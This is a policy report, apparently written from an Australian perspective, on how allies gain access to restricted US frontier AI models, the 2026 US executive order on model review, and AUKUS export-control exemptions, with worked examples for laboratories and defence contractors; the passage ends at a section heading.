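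Government approval of this kind may not last. OpenAI objected to it becoming "the long-term default", and Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile and ad hoc. An executive order of 2 June asked developers only to submit models for testing voluntarily, but ten days later Commerce threatened one developer with criminal penalties. Gatra Priyandita of ASPI thought the episode did not prove that public access to advanced AI was ending. He suggested that the market might divide into constrained public models, stronger ones for trusted organisations, and classified ones for national security agencies.

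The ban on foreign nationals looks like a hurried response to one problem, but the US government's wish to review the most capable models before release appears to be lasting. Australia needs a different remedy for each. An exemption for allies, agreed in advance, could prevent a repeat of 12 June. It would help less with a release like that of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to a short list of customers at the government's request. OpenAI left Australians off that list without an order barring them, so an exemption from such orders would not have given them access.

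## How access to restricted models is granted

An organisation must be on a list of approved users to use a restricted model. This practice is called selective access: a developer releases a model to chosen organisations before releasing it to the general public, or instead of doing so. The process normally starts when the company's researchers find that a new model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems, and doubt that safeguards would stop the public from misusing it. The company then picks partners who can put the model to good use, consults the US government, and sets terms. Later it may add partners, release a safer version to everyone, or end the programme.

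An allied government can ask the developer for access to a restricted model, or ask the US government to support its request. Until June 2026, the developer's decision mattered most. US officials have since taken a larger role in choosing users, but they have not published a procedure for foreign governments to apply.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The first group included AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Most members were American. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reported that only the United States and United Kingdom governments had access. Britain probably got early access partly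 because its AI Security Institute could test the model for Anthropic.

By early June, members, who could use Mythos Preview only for defensive work, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Non-members also benefited when software they used was fixed. An Australian bank that runs Windows, for example, gets Microsoft's fixes, but it could not use Mythos Preview to check payment software it had written itself.

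Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It is not publicly known whether US officials could veto a country. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

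Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not an entry requirement, but it shows why organisations in smaller countries may struggle to qualify. Australia has about 28 million people, so even an attack on a utility that served all of them would affect far fewer than 100 million. An Australian software company with customers around the world would have a better case.

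Anthropic would not confirm which countries it had added. The Financial Times listed Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and several European countries including Switzerland, according to IDM. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model* also cites the Financial Times as reporting that access now extended across the Five Eyes. Five Eyes membership may have helped, but it can't have been required, since the list includes non-members such as India, which has no defence treaty with the United States, and Switzerland, which is neutral.

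Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, and it planned to give many more of them Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks through its Cyber Verification Program. It wanted to move quickly because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

At the time, Anthropic said that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Australian members of Glasswing therefore had access to a model of that class at most a week before the public did, though Fable 5 blocked much of the hacking help that made Mythos Preview useful to them.

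### How Australian organisations joined

Australia first approached the developer, Anthropic, about access to Mythos Preview. While the model was still limited to the first group of users, Anthropic's chief lawyer flew to Australia for closed-door meetings with senior officials. Australian access was on the agenda, according to ABC's *AI firm Anthropic's 'dangerous' Mythos model fuelling government's desire to lure company*. The government had signed its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic six days before the company announced the model.

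Insurance Business reported that Anthropic also briefed the Reserve Bank, the Treasury and 170 representatives of what Australian law calls Systems of National Significance. These include banks, grocery chains, transport operators and health services. At the briefings, Anthropic warned them about what such models could do but did not give them access to the model.

When Anthropic opened the programme to Australians in June, a spokesperson said access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or that build or operate systems in core sectors. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports that members may disclose that they belong. The office of the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, declined to give details, according to *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a press summary on the website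 of independent MP Kate Chaney.

Canada was more open about its access, with its AI minister, Evan Solomon, telling reporters that the federal government had joined Project Glasswing through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI through Project Glasswing* (2026). There may be good reasons not to tell attackers which Australian companies are scanning their own code, but the secrecy makes it hard for an Australian hospital network or water utility to know whether organisations like it can get access.

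Australia received its invitation eight weeks after the first group. Organisations that needed time to meet the security requirements waited longer for access.

### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak for its cyber model and, as with Glasswing, the developer judged the risk and chose the users. The company gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

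GPT-5.6 was different because OpenAI had planned to release it to everyone. The company showed US officials the model before launch and, at their request, released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

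On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The restricted stage had lasted about two weeks, and most American businesses had to wait, as did Australian ones. This time US officials, rather than the developer, had decided that the model needed a restricted stage, and OpenAI waited for their agreement before ending it.

A week later CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can ask a company to remove an organisation from its access list without formally approving anything.

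### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had already set out a process for restricted releases in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The process begins with classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether the model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

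The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is formally voluntary. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but Trump shelved it in May because he worried about slowing American companies down.

The 30 days come before the partner stage, so the public can wait longer than that, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 March and uses the full 30 days, its partners get the model on 31 March. If the partner stage then lasts two weeks, as it did for GPT-5.6, everyone else gets it on 14 April. An Australian agency on the partner list would get the model 30 days after the NSA, and an ordinary Australian business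 would get it 44 days after the NSA.

The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to write by the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The agencies met the deadline, but the White House decided not to publish the framework.

*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the US framework for reviewing AI models, based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework applies only to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which should keep the review from adding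 months to development. Several officials conduct the review instead of a single office, so Australian diplomats would have no obvious contact.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created one anyway, because officials now determine what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department's directive shut down Anthropic's models. Conner sees that directive as an implicit threat behind every later request.

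Some on the right share this criticism, so it is more than a partisan complaint about Trump. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

Others read the order as a modest measure. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* welcomed an approach that avoided imposing a regulatory framework, and CSIS titled its piece *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The Congressional Research Service also found that the order stops short of formal licensing, but its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

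Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to enforce the order as a permit system, because the president cannot create one by executive order alone and the order cites no law that would authorise one.

The Commerce Department claims powers under export law that are separate from the order. A developer that turns down a request risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic, and even an unlawful letter can keep a model offline until a judge intervenes. The largest developers now have strong reasons to get the government's agreement before a major release, which in practice gives officials most of the control they would have under a licensing system.

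Australians might be better off with a formal system for granting access. An Australian company that wants American chips can look up whether it needs a licence, but it cannot look up whether it could become a trusted partner with access to restricted models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments can reasonably review dangerous models before release, but objects that roughly 100 organisations have access under unpublished criteria. De Mooy wants written reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, and release by default when the review period ends. The US government could also publish the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping its test methods secret, as it has long done for encryption.

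### Whether an ally can be a trusted partner

Trump's order does not mention allies. It directs agencies to help critical infrastructure operators obtain AI cyber tools, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The broader clause on trusted partners gives their purpose as promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening "the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", without limiting either to the United States. Australian officials could argue that ASD's search for flaws in shared software serves that purpose, but US officials would be free to disagree.

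Even if they agreed, Australia would get access after the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the 30 days as an exclusive preview for the US government. During that time, the US National Security Agency (NSA) could tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) what it was finding, but ASD could not use the model on Australian systems.

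The unpublished framework might settle whether allies qualify. When the agencies finished it, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. By September, even American companies were unsure who belonged to the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

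The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Anthropic could not admit ASD to a future programme without breaking its arrangement with Washington, even if it wanted to. Conner had warned in an earlier article that secrecy would let a president give one political party early access and deny it to the other. A president could just as easily cut off an ally's access during a trade dispute, and the ally might not learn the reason.

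The order also set up a clearinghouse, which opened in July, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Australia may gain more from this part of the order, because faster patches would protect Australian organisations even if none of them had access to the models.

### What Australians can use now

Mythos 5.1 is the newest restricted model with a publicly described user group. In September, Anthropic limited it to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, while its safer counterpart, Fable 5.1, was available to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

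| Australian user | Access on the public record | Main terms | Wait after the first US users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | ASD joined Glasswing in June and said in September that it had the most advanced models available | Defensive use, after meeting Anthropic's security requirements | At least eight weeks for Mythos Preview, unknown for later versions |
| Critical infrastructure and core suppliers | Some unnamed companies joined Glasswing in June | The same | The same |
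| Ordinary business | Fable 5.1 and other public models | Standard commercial terms | About two weeks for GPT-5.6 |

Bradshaw's statement in September did not make clear which version ASD has, and as of early December no one had publicly confirmed that ASD or any other Australian agency had Mythos 5 or a later version. If ASD had Mythos 5 by the September hearing, it got access between a few days and about three months later than the American institutions that were approved in June.

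Even less is known about access for critical infrastructure, because the Australian companies in Glasswing remain unnamed. Anthropic selects each organisation individually, so being Australian or belonging to an important sector does not by itself qualify a company. As of June, Anthropic was also working on a more standard programme for vetted users of Mythos 5, but had no clear timeline. Published entry rules would help Australian operators more than an informal promise to include allies, because each company could check what it needed to do.

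An ordinary business can use Fable 5.1 without asking either government. It pays the same base price as its American competitors, US$10 per million input tokens and US$50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The data terms may still be a problem for some businesses. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, whereas paid users of earlier models could opt out, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but a bank or hospital with strict rules about customer records may be unable to accept even temporary storage.

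Anthropic also changed its privacy policy after the June directive so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it collects this information, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. Australian businesses would then lose access while their American competitors kept it.

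## AUKUS defence trade without licences, and the controls Australia adopted for it

Australian companies have one written exemption from US export licensing, with published conditions they can check themselves, but it covers military technology. Since 1 September 2024, approved companies in Australia, Britain and the United States have been able to send each other most weapons, parts, designs and military software without a licence. Australia changed its export law to get the exemption, and the changes affect university laboratories as well as arms manufacturers.

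### The bargain

In the US defence act for 2024, Congress required the president to exempt most commercial defence trade with Australia or Britain from licensing if he certified that the country had export controls comparable to American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The controls had to cover both goods and knowledge, including when a buyer passes either on to someone else.

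The State Department certified Australia and the United Kingdom on 15 August 2024. According to Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026), each country also had to exempt American companies from its own licensing requirements. The department then wrote the American exemption into section 126.7 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

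Australia had passed its part of the agreement into law in March 2024. The new law requires permits for three activities that US law already controlled: sharing sensitive technology with foreigners inside the country, passing on exported items abroad, and helping foreigners with military equipment overseas. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act* (2024) observed that the changes made Australia's system look more like the American one.

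The exemption covers only direct sales by companies, not Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government sells equipment to another government. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade was made through such sales, and the department told the Congressional Research Service in January 2026 that it was not changing the process for Australia or Britain. Figures for the share of trade that the exemption covers therefore leave out most of what Australia buys.

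### The conditions in section 126.7

A company first has to check that everyone involved is eligible. American companies must be registered with the State Department. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically under the final version of the rule, published in the Federal Register (2025). Australian companies, universities and state governments must join a list of authorised users. They apply through Defence Export Controls, the Australian regulator, which vets them and sends the application to Washington for a second check. Anyone with access to the item must also be eligible, including subcontractors and some freight companies.

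The item must then go to, or stay within, the physical territory of Australia, Britain or the United States. Data on a server in Sydney counts as being in Australia. Several companies objected that the territorial limit left out contractors who support allied forces overseas, so in December 2025 the State Department added a narrower exemption for them, covering equipment that first left the United States under a licence or other approval.

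Next, the company checks the Excluded Technology List, which covers items the State Department still reviews case by case. The original list, in the interim rule published in the Federal Register (2024), includes much missile technology, cluster munitions, naval nuclear propulsion, certain naval sonar and classified encryption equipment. An excluded part remains excluded even after a manufacturer installs it in something else.

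The department had also proposed excluding certain source code from the exemption, but dropped the idea after five commenters objected. Some argued that partners need source code to develop and integrate systems together. The exclusion would have made the exemption much less useful for AI.

American exporters still have to apply for a licence for excluded items, but they get a faster answer. The department aims to decide within 30 days if the export supports an agreement between governments, and within 45 days otherwise.

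The exemption also does not cover transfers above the dollar thresholds at which US law required the department to notify Congress, or the manufacture abroad of "significant military equipment" as defined in ITAR. The department tells exporters to calculate the value per shipment, so a large contract can still qualify. Congress ended the notification requirement for exempt transfers in its 2026 defence act, but the final rule of 30 December 2025 still contained these limits.

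Finally, the company must keep records. It decides for itself whether it meets the conditions, and is liable if it is wrong. An Australian company that uses Australia's matching exemption to send something abroad must also tell Defence Export Controls the item, recipient, country and date beforehand, and keep its records for five years.

An export that meets all these conditions needs no licence, but the item remains subject to ITAR after it arrives in Australia. ITAR also covers anything an Australian company makes from technical data it received under the exemption. The company needs the State Department's permission to sell such a product to Japan, for example.

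### The Commerce Department's changes

The Commerce Department had already relaxed its rules in April 2024, although Congress had not required it to. It removed licence requirements for Australia and Britain on less sensitive military items under the EAR, many satellite parts, and the dual-use goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement treats as sensitive. These changes affected more than 1,800 licences worth over US$7.5 billion, according to *Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, a presentation by Johnson, Heidema and other officials from the three governments. Companies saved an average of three weeks' processing time per licence.

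The Commerce Department's export rules for Australia are simpler than the ITAR exemption because the buyer does not have to join a list. Some items still need a licence, mainly firearms and certain chemicals. In September 2024 the department introduced worldwide licence requirements for some quantum computing and advanced semiconductor technology. It offered an exception for countries that adopt equivalent controls, so Australia again gets easier access by matching American rules.

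### Three new offences in Australia

Australia's Defence and Strategic Goods List sets out the military items (Part 1) and dual-use items (Part 2) that the government controls. The list covers technology as well as goods, and defines technology much as US export law does. The table shows the activities that now require a permit.

| Section | Activity | What it covers | Main exemption, besides AUKUS |
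|---|---|---|---|
| 10A | Giving listed technology to a foreign person in Australia | Both parts of the list | People and organisations from 31 countries |
| 10B | Passing on an Australian export from one place overseas to another | Military items and the more sensitive dual-use items | For dual-use items, transfers within, to or from the 31 countries |
| 10C | Helping a foreign person overseas with military equipment, if the helper is Australian | Military items only | Recipients from, and in, the other Five Eyes countries |

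The penalties took effect on 1 March 2025. An offender can receive up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to A$825,000, according to Defence Export Controls' *Export Control Changes* (2024).

The Australian Government's *Defence Trade Controls (Foreign Country) Instrument 2024* (2024) names the 31 exempt countries. Most are in Europe, but the list also includes the United States, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea and Argentina. It omits China and Australia's neighbours Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. The defence minister can add a country if it belongs to all four of the main international export control groups, or if adding it serves Australia's national interest. The exemption does not cover Australia's most sensitive technologies, which are listed separately.

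Researchers have an exception for work they intend to publish. Until September 2024 it covered only basic research. It now also covers applied research, unless someone has restricted publication for security or defence reasons. Even a temporary restriction removes the exception for as long as the restriction lasts.

The exception for fundamental research may not cover software. The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2024* (2024) defines controlled technology as either "technology" or "software", and exempts the results of fundamental research only under "technology". AI code that a research group writes for a listed product may therefore be controlled even if the group plans to publish it.

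### Two researchers in one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Melbourne studies how underwater vehicles can navigate without GPS. It has two foreign doctoral students, one from South Korea and one from Singapore. Neither is a permanent resident of Australia or holds a security clearance.

At first the group works on general methods that it plans to publish. Both students can see all the research, and the university does not need a permit.

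A defence contractor then pays the group to adapt its methods for a military vehicle, and the contract forbids publication without the contractor's approval. If the new designs are on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, the supervisor can still share them with the South Korean student without a permit, but she needs one before sharing them with the Singaporean student. Giving him access to the project's online folder would count as sharing. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a supervisor needs a permit to show a foreign student blueprints for a hypersonic vehicle.

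Each permit covers one person, so a laboratory with ten students from countries outside the list would need ten permits. Some supervisors may keep those students off defence projects instead. Australia could lose useful researchers that way, though the government can reasonably want to know who works on military designs.

The South Korean student's exemption also has limits. If she returns to Seoul and the supervisor emails her the designs, the supervisor is supplying technology overseas and will generally need a permit. If the US Navy sends ITAR-controlled data to the laboratory, the university needs US authorisation to show it to either student, because Australia's list of exempt countries has no effect on US law.

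Australian export law treats any citizen or permanent resident as Australian, whatever other nationalities they hold, whereas the ITAR also take those other nationalities into account. Since 2024, a separate ITAR exemption has allowed Australian dual nationals to receive classified items if they have a high enough security clearance and work for an eligible employer.

### AI software for an underwater drone

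Suppose a company in Adelaide and a company in Connecticut are developing AI software for a navy's underwater drone. The Adelaide company is an authorised user, and the Connecticut company is registered with the State Department. One program steers the drone around obstacles, and another uses sonar to identify ships.

The steering program comes under ITAR if the companies design it for a military drone, but they can probably share it without a licence. The State Department's exclusions for submarines and underwater drones mostly concern crewed vessels, classified payloads and classified ways of making drones harder to detect. The department removed a broader exclusion for drone manufacturing knowledge before the rule took effect. The two companies can therefore exchange source code and the trained model's weights, which are part of the software, as they work. The Adelaide company also has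 to check Australia's excluded list, because the two countries' lists do not match exactly.

The sonar program may need a licence. The American list excludes some naval sonar systems and technical data directly related to them, even if none of it is classified. If the program is for one of these systems, the Connecticut company must apply to the State Department before sharing its work. The companies would benefit from keeping the two programs separate, so that they can continue exchanging the steering code while they wait.

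If the companies made the same steering software for a civilian drone that inspects pipelines, the software would probably come under the EAR instead and would be unlikely to need a licence for export to Australia.

The training data, which might be recordings from the drone's sonar, are harder to classify. The State Department addressed a similar question when a commenter asked it to confirm that the ITAR do not cover information gathered by certain spacecraft. The department declined to confirm this as a general rule, but wrote in the Federal Register that information is not "directly related" to a piece of military equipment just because the equipment collected it.

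By that reasoning, ITAR probably does not cover recordings of waves and passing fishing boats, but it probably does cover recordings that reveal how far away the sonar can detect a submarine. Section 126.7 does not cover sending controlled data to the Philippines, so the companies could not rely on it to have a firm in Manila label the controlled recordings. Australian law could apply even to the ordinary recordings if the companies cannot develop the military software without them.

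The companies also use a commercial frontier model to write code. An engineer who pastes controlled code into a prompt sends technical data to the model's provider, so ITAR apply. The exemption in section 126.7 covers this transfer only if the provider is registered with the State Department, the data stay in the three countries, and everyone who can read them is eligible. A provider that stores prompts and employs engineers from many countries may find it difficult to meet these conditions. The companies can avoid the problem by keeping controlled code out of their prompts or by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

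Section 126.7 removes only ITAR licence requirements, and general commercial models come under the EAR, so it gives the Adelaide company no right to use the model. The Commerce Department's April 2024 changes removed requirements based on the department's control list and a few rules about cameras and thermal imaging, but Johnson and colleagues note that most restrictions based on who uses an item, or for what, stayed the same. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied partly on a restriction of that kind, concerning foreign military intelligence. The Adelaide company would still have lost access to Fable 5 on 13 June, along with everyone else.

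The exemption might have helped indirectly. If the Connecticut company had been among the institutions approved on 26 June, it could have used Mythos 5 to write code and then sent the code to its partner in Adelaide without a licence, although the partner could not have used the model itself.

Treating frontier models as military items would not solve the problem. The State Department would probably put a general-purpose model in Category XXI of its munitions list, which covers items that do not fit elsewhere. The Excluded Technology List excludes everything in that category unless the department specifically makes it eligible.

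It is less clear whether the model's provider is supplying a "defence service" when the model helps an Australian engineer design a military drone. ITAR controls American help with designing weapons, even when nobody transfers technical data. If the model's answers counted as such help, section 126.7 could allow them where both companies were eligible, but the resulting software would come under ITAR. The State Department's two AUKUS rules do not address the question.

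### How much trade has moved

The Australian government estimated in 2024 that the new arrangements could cover 70% of defence exports from the United States to Australia under ITAR and 80% of those under the EAR. Australian exporters would no longer need about 900 permits a year for shipments worth A$5 billion to the United States and Britain. About 200 British permits for exports to Australia worth A$129 million a year would also no longer be needed.

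These figures measure how much trade was eligible for the exemption, not how much has used it. By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users, which suggests that companies find the exemption worth having. The State Department's final rule does not give a separate figure for Australia or the value of the trade.

The department examined three months of licence applications for Australia and Britain. It found that about 18% were for items on the Excluded Technology List, which it had processed in an average of 16.6 days. The other 82% are more surprising, because the list did not exclude those items from the exemption. Some exporters presumably failed another condition, perhaps because the recipient was not yet an authorised user. Others may have applied out of habit or caution, since a company with a licence need not worry that it has misread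 the exemption.

Officials evidently thought companies were being too cautious. On 18 February 2026, following a commitment at that winter's AUSMIN talks, senior Australian and American defence officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The letters do not change any law, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). They may still reassure a company's lawyers that its government customer wants it to use the exemption.

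There is some evidence that the exemption has practical benefits. Johnson and colleagues report that Britain used it to let Australian military personnel train on American equipment in British facilities. Without the exemption, officials would have spent months just identifying the older equipment, then had to amend dozens of agreements. In another case, an American company delivered an urgent British order within days.

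In February 2026 Australia also stopped offering a type of general export licence for low-risk goods. Australian Defence Magazine's *DEC retires Australian General Licence* (2026) reports that use of the licence had fallen partly because the 2024 law made exports to the United States and Britain easier. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, because few exporters had ever used the licence.

### AI under Pillar Two

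The three governments' joint work on AI falls under AUKUS Pillar Two, which covers advanced military technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) notes critics' complaints that Pillar Two had progressed slowly compared with the submarine programme.

On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers announced Pillar Two's first "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) gives 2027 as the start of delivery. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), Richard Marles said the three countries were putting in "real money".

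AI will probably be important to the project. Radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so an underwater drone often has to navigate and interpret sensor data without human help. Software for this could qualify for the exemption, as in the Adelaide example, but the payloads may have more difficulty qualifying because the American list excludes certain sonar systems and design knowledge for equipment used only in classified payloads.

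One commenter warned that the exclusions for underwater vessels would disrupt both the submarine programme and Pillar Two. The State Department kept the exclusions, and said that exporters could apply for licences or use another exemption, section 126.4, which covers cooperative projects between governments. A project run by three defence departments has a good chance of qualifying for that exemption. A small Australian company with an idea for a new sensor but no government contract would more likely have to find an American partner and wait for a licence.

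### Shared industry or American control

Supporters of the arrangement see it as the start of a shared defence industry. Companies in all three countries can compete for work and exchange designs, and the exemption covers trade in every direction among them. Australia and Britain have also had some influence on the rules. The three governments jointly consulted industry and universities in May 2024, according to the Australian Government (2024). The State Department also added the exemption for supporting forces overseas after talks with both allies.

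Australia's controls differ in part from American law. Australia exempted researchers from 31 countries, and its control over items passed on overseas ends after six months or a year, while American control under ITAR has no such time limit.

Critics can point to two changes that the State Department refused to make. Several commenters argued that if Australia's export controls were comparable to America's, an Australian licence should be enough to sell a jointly developed product to another country. The department replied that comparable controls help prevent illegal transfers, but that each government has its own security and foreign policy interests to consider when approving a sale. It also declined to relax the rule that keeps an American component under ITAR after an Australian company builds it into a larger product.

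The department's reasoning is fair, since two governments with equally good controls can disagree about whether to arm a particular country. But Washington kept final approval over where Australian products containing American technology can go, even though it judged Australia's system good enough to protect that technology. The department added that without control over products made from American data, US law would have required it to exclude many more items from the exemption.

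For a company that sells only to the three governments, the exemption removes paperwork and has few drawbacks. But an Australian company that hopes to sell its AI software to Japan or South Korea may need the State Department's approval for every later sale outside the three countries if it uses American technical data to improve its code. It therefore has good reason to keep a version that its engineers developed without that data.

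## How the two governments consult on AI, and where they disagree

Published rules set out the conditions for licence-free defence trade by Australian companies, but no published rule gives Australia similar access to commercial AI models. Australian officials therefore have to talk to their American counterparts, preferably before Washington decides. The two governments talk often, but the Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, does not take part in either of the main ministerial meetings.

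| Channel | American side | Australian side | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSMIN | Secretaries of State and Defense | Foreign and defence ministers | Set priorities for the alliance and start joint projects |
| Five Country Ministerial | Homeland security | Home affairs | Agree on common aims with Britain, Canada and New Zealand |
| Intelligence and cyber agencies | NSA and others | ASD and others | Share intelligence and publish joint security advice |
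| AI safety institutes | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Test models and compare methods |

None of these channels can stop Commerce from imposing a licence requirement. Their value to Australia depends on how much influence the American participants have over the officials who decide.

### AUSMIN

AUSMIN is the regular meeting of the US and Australian foreign and defence ministers. At the 40th, in Washington on 8 December 2025, Penny Wong and Richard Marles met Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. *Cyber security a key plank of latest AUSMIN announcements* (Dougherty and Hollingworth, 2025) mentions no decision on AI. It reports that the ministers set up a working group against online scams, to which the State Department planned to contribute more than US$10 million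 and Australia up to A$10 million. Hegseth also endorsed a two-year plan for the two countries to make and maintain missiles together.

The same meeting led to the February 2026 letters that encouraged companies to use the AUKUS exemption. That was possible at AUSMIN because the State Department runs the ITAR and the two defence departments are the industry's main customers. Rubio has less say over AI because the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the chip-licensing list without consulting him, and BIS can send letters like the one in June immediately and in private.

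The AUSMIN ministers do not appear to have met in 2026 as of early December, so the four of them have not discussed the June shutdown in that forum. Marles and Hegseth met in Singapore on 27 October. The American account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Hegseth and Marles Agree to Speed Up Force Posture Work* (2026), covers air bases, logistics, AUKUS and munitions, but not AI. Such accounts leave a lot out, and the two men may have discussed AI privately.

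### The August communiqué

Australia chaired a meeting of Five Eyes home affairs and security ministers in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, about ten weeks after the June order. Their communiqué, the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has three short paragraphs on AI and national security.

In the second, the ministers committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models". This is the closest the United States has come to promising allies access in writing, but the commitment is to work with companies. The ministers did not say that the United States would let those companies serve Australia, or specify who would get access, such as intelligence agencies or water utilities. They also did not define "timely". Under the US review process, an Australian agency might get a model on the same day as the NSA or a month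 later, and American officials could call both timely.

The ministers said the purpose of this access was to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security". President Trump's executive order of 2 June uses very similar terms to explain why developers may give "trusted partners" a model before its public release. The similarity may only reflect drafting habits, but Australian officials can now argue that an American cabinet department has accepted in writing that access for allies serves the order's purposes. That argument is useful when asking to be included among the trusted partners, though it doesn't oblige anyone to agree.

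In the third paragraph of the communiqué, the ministers wrote that they had "discussed" the characteristics of a model that "may require additional government scrutiny", but it records no agreement on those characteristics. On terrorism, by contrast, they wrote that they had "agreed upon a range of actions". If the five governments agreed on the characteristics, Australia could predict which models Washington was likely to restrict and ask for access early.

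They also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which each government's officials talked through their own response to an invented crisis. A joint exercise could have tested what happens when one of the five cuts off the other four.

### The missing duty to consult

The communiqué does not require the United States to warn or consult its partners before withdrawing a model. The ANZUS treaty's duty to consult applies only to threats in the Pacific. Australia could argue that losing a cyber-defence tool during an attack was such a threat, but it would be harder to argue that losing Fable 5 for three weeks was one.

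A long notice period would not have worked in June. Less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and the Commerce Department's letter, and a government that believes a model is dangerous will not wait a week for Australia's response. The United States could more realistically be required to tell allied agencies when it issues an order, then decide within a few days whether to exempt them. Commerce had time for that, since it took two weeks to approve its first list of American institutions.

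Later public statements do not appear to fill the gap. In late October, the foreign ministers of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) agreed to invest more than US$85 million in AI capacity around the Indo-Pacific, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. The agreement does not settle who may use American models. On 24 November, Wong told parliament that Australia would work with partners on "building trust between countries" and "cooperating when things go wrong", as Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026) reported. These are Australia's aims, and Washington has made no matching public commitment.

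### Intelligence and cyber agencies

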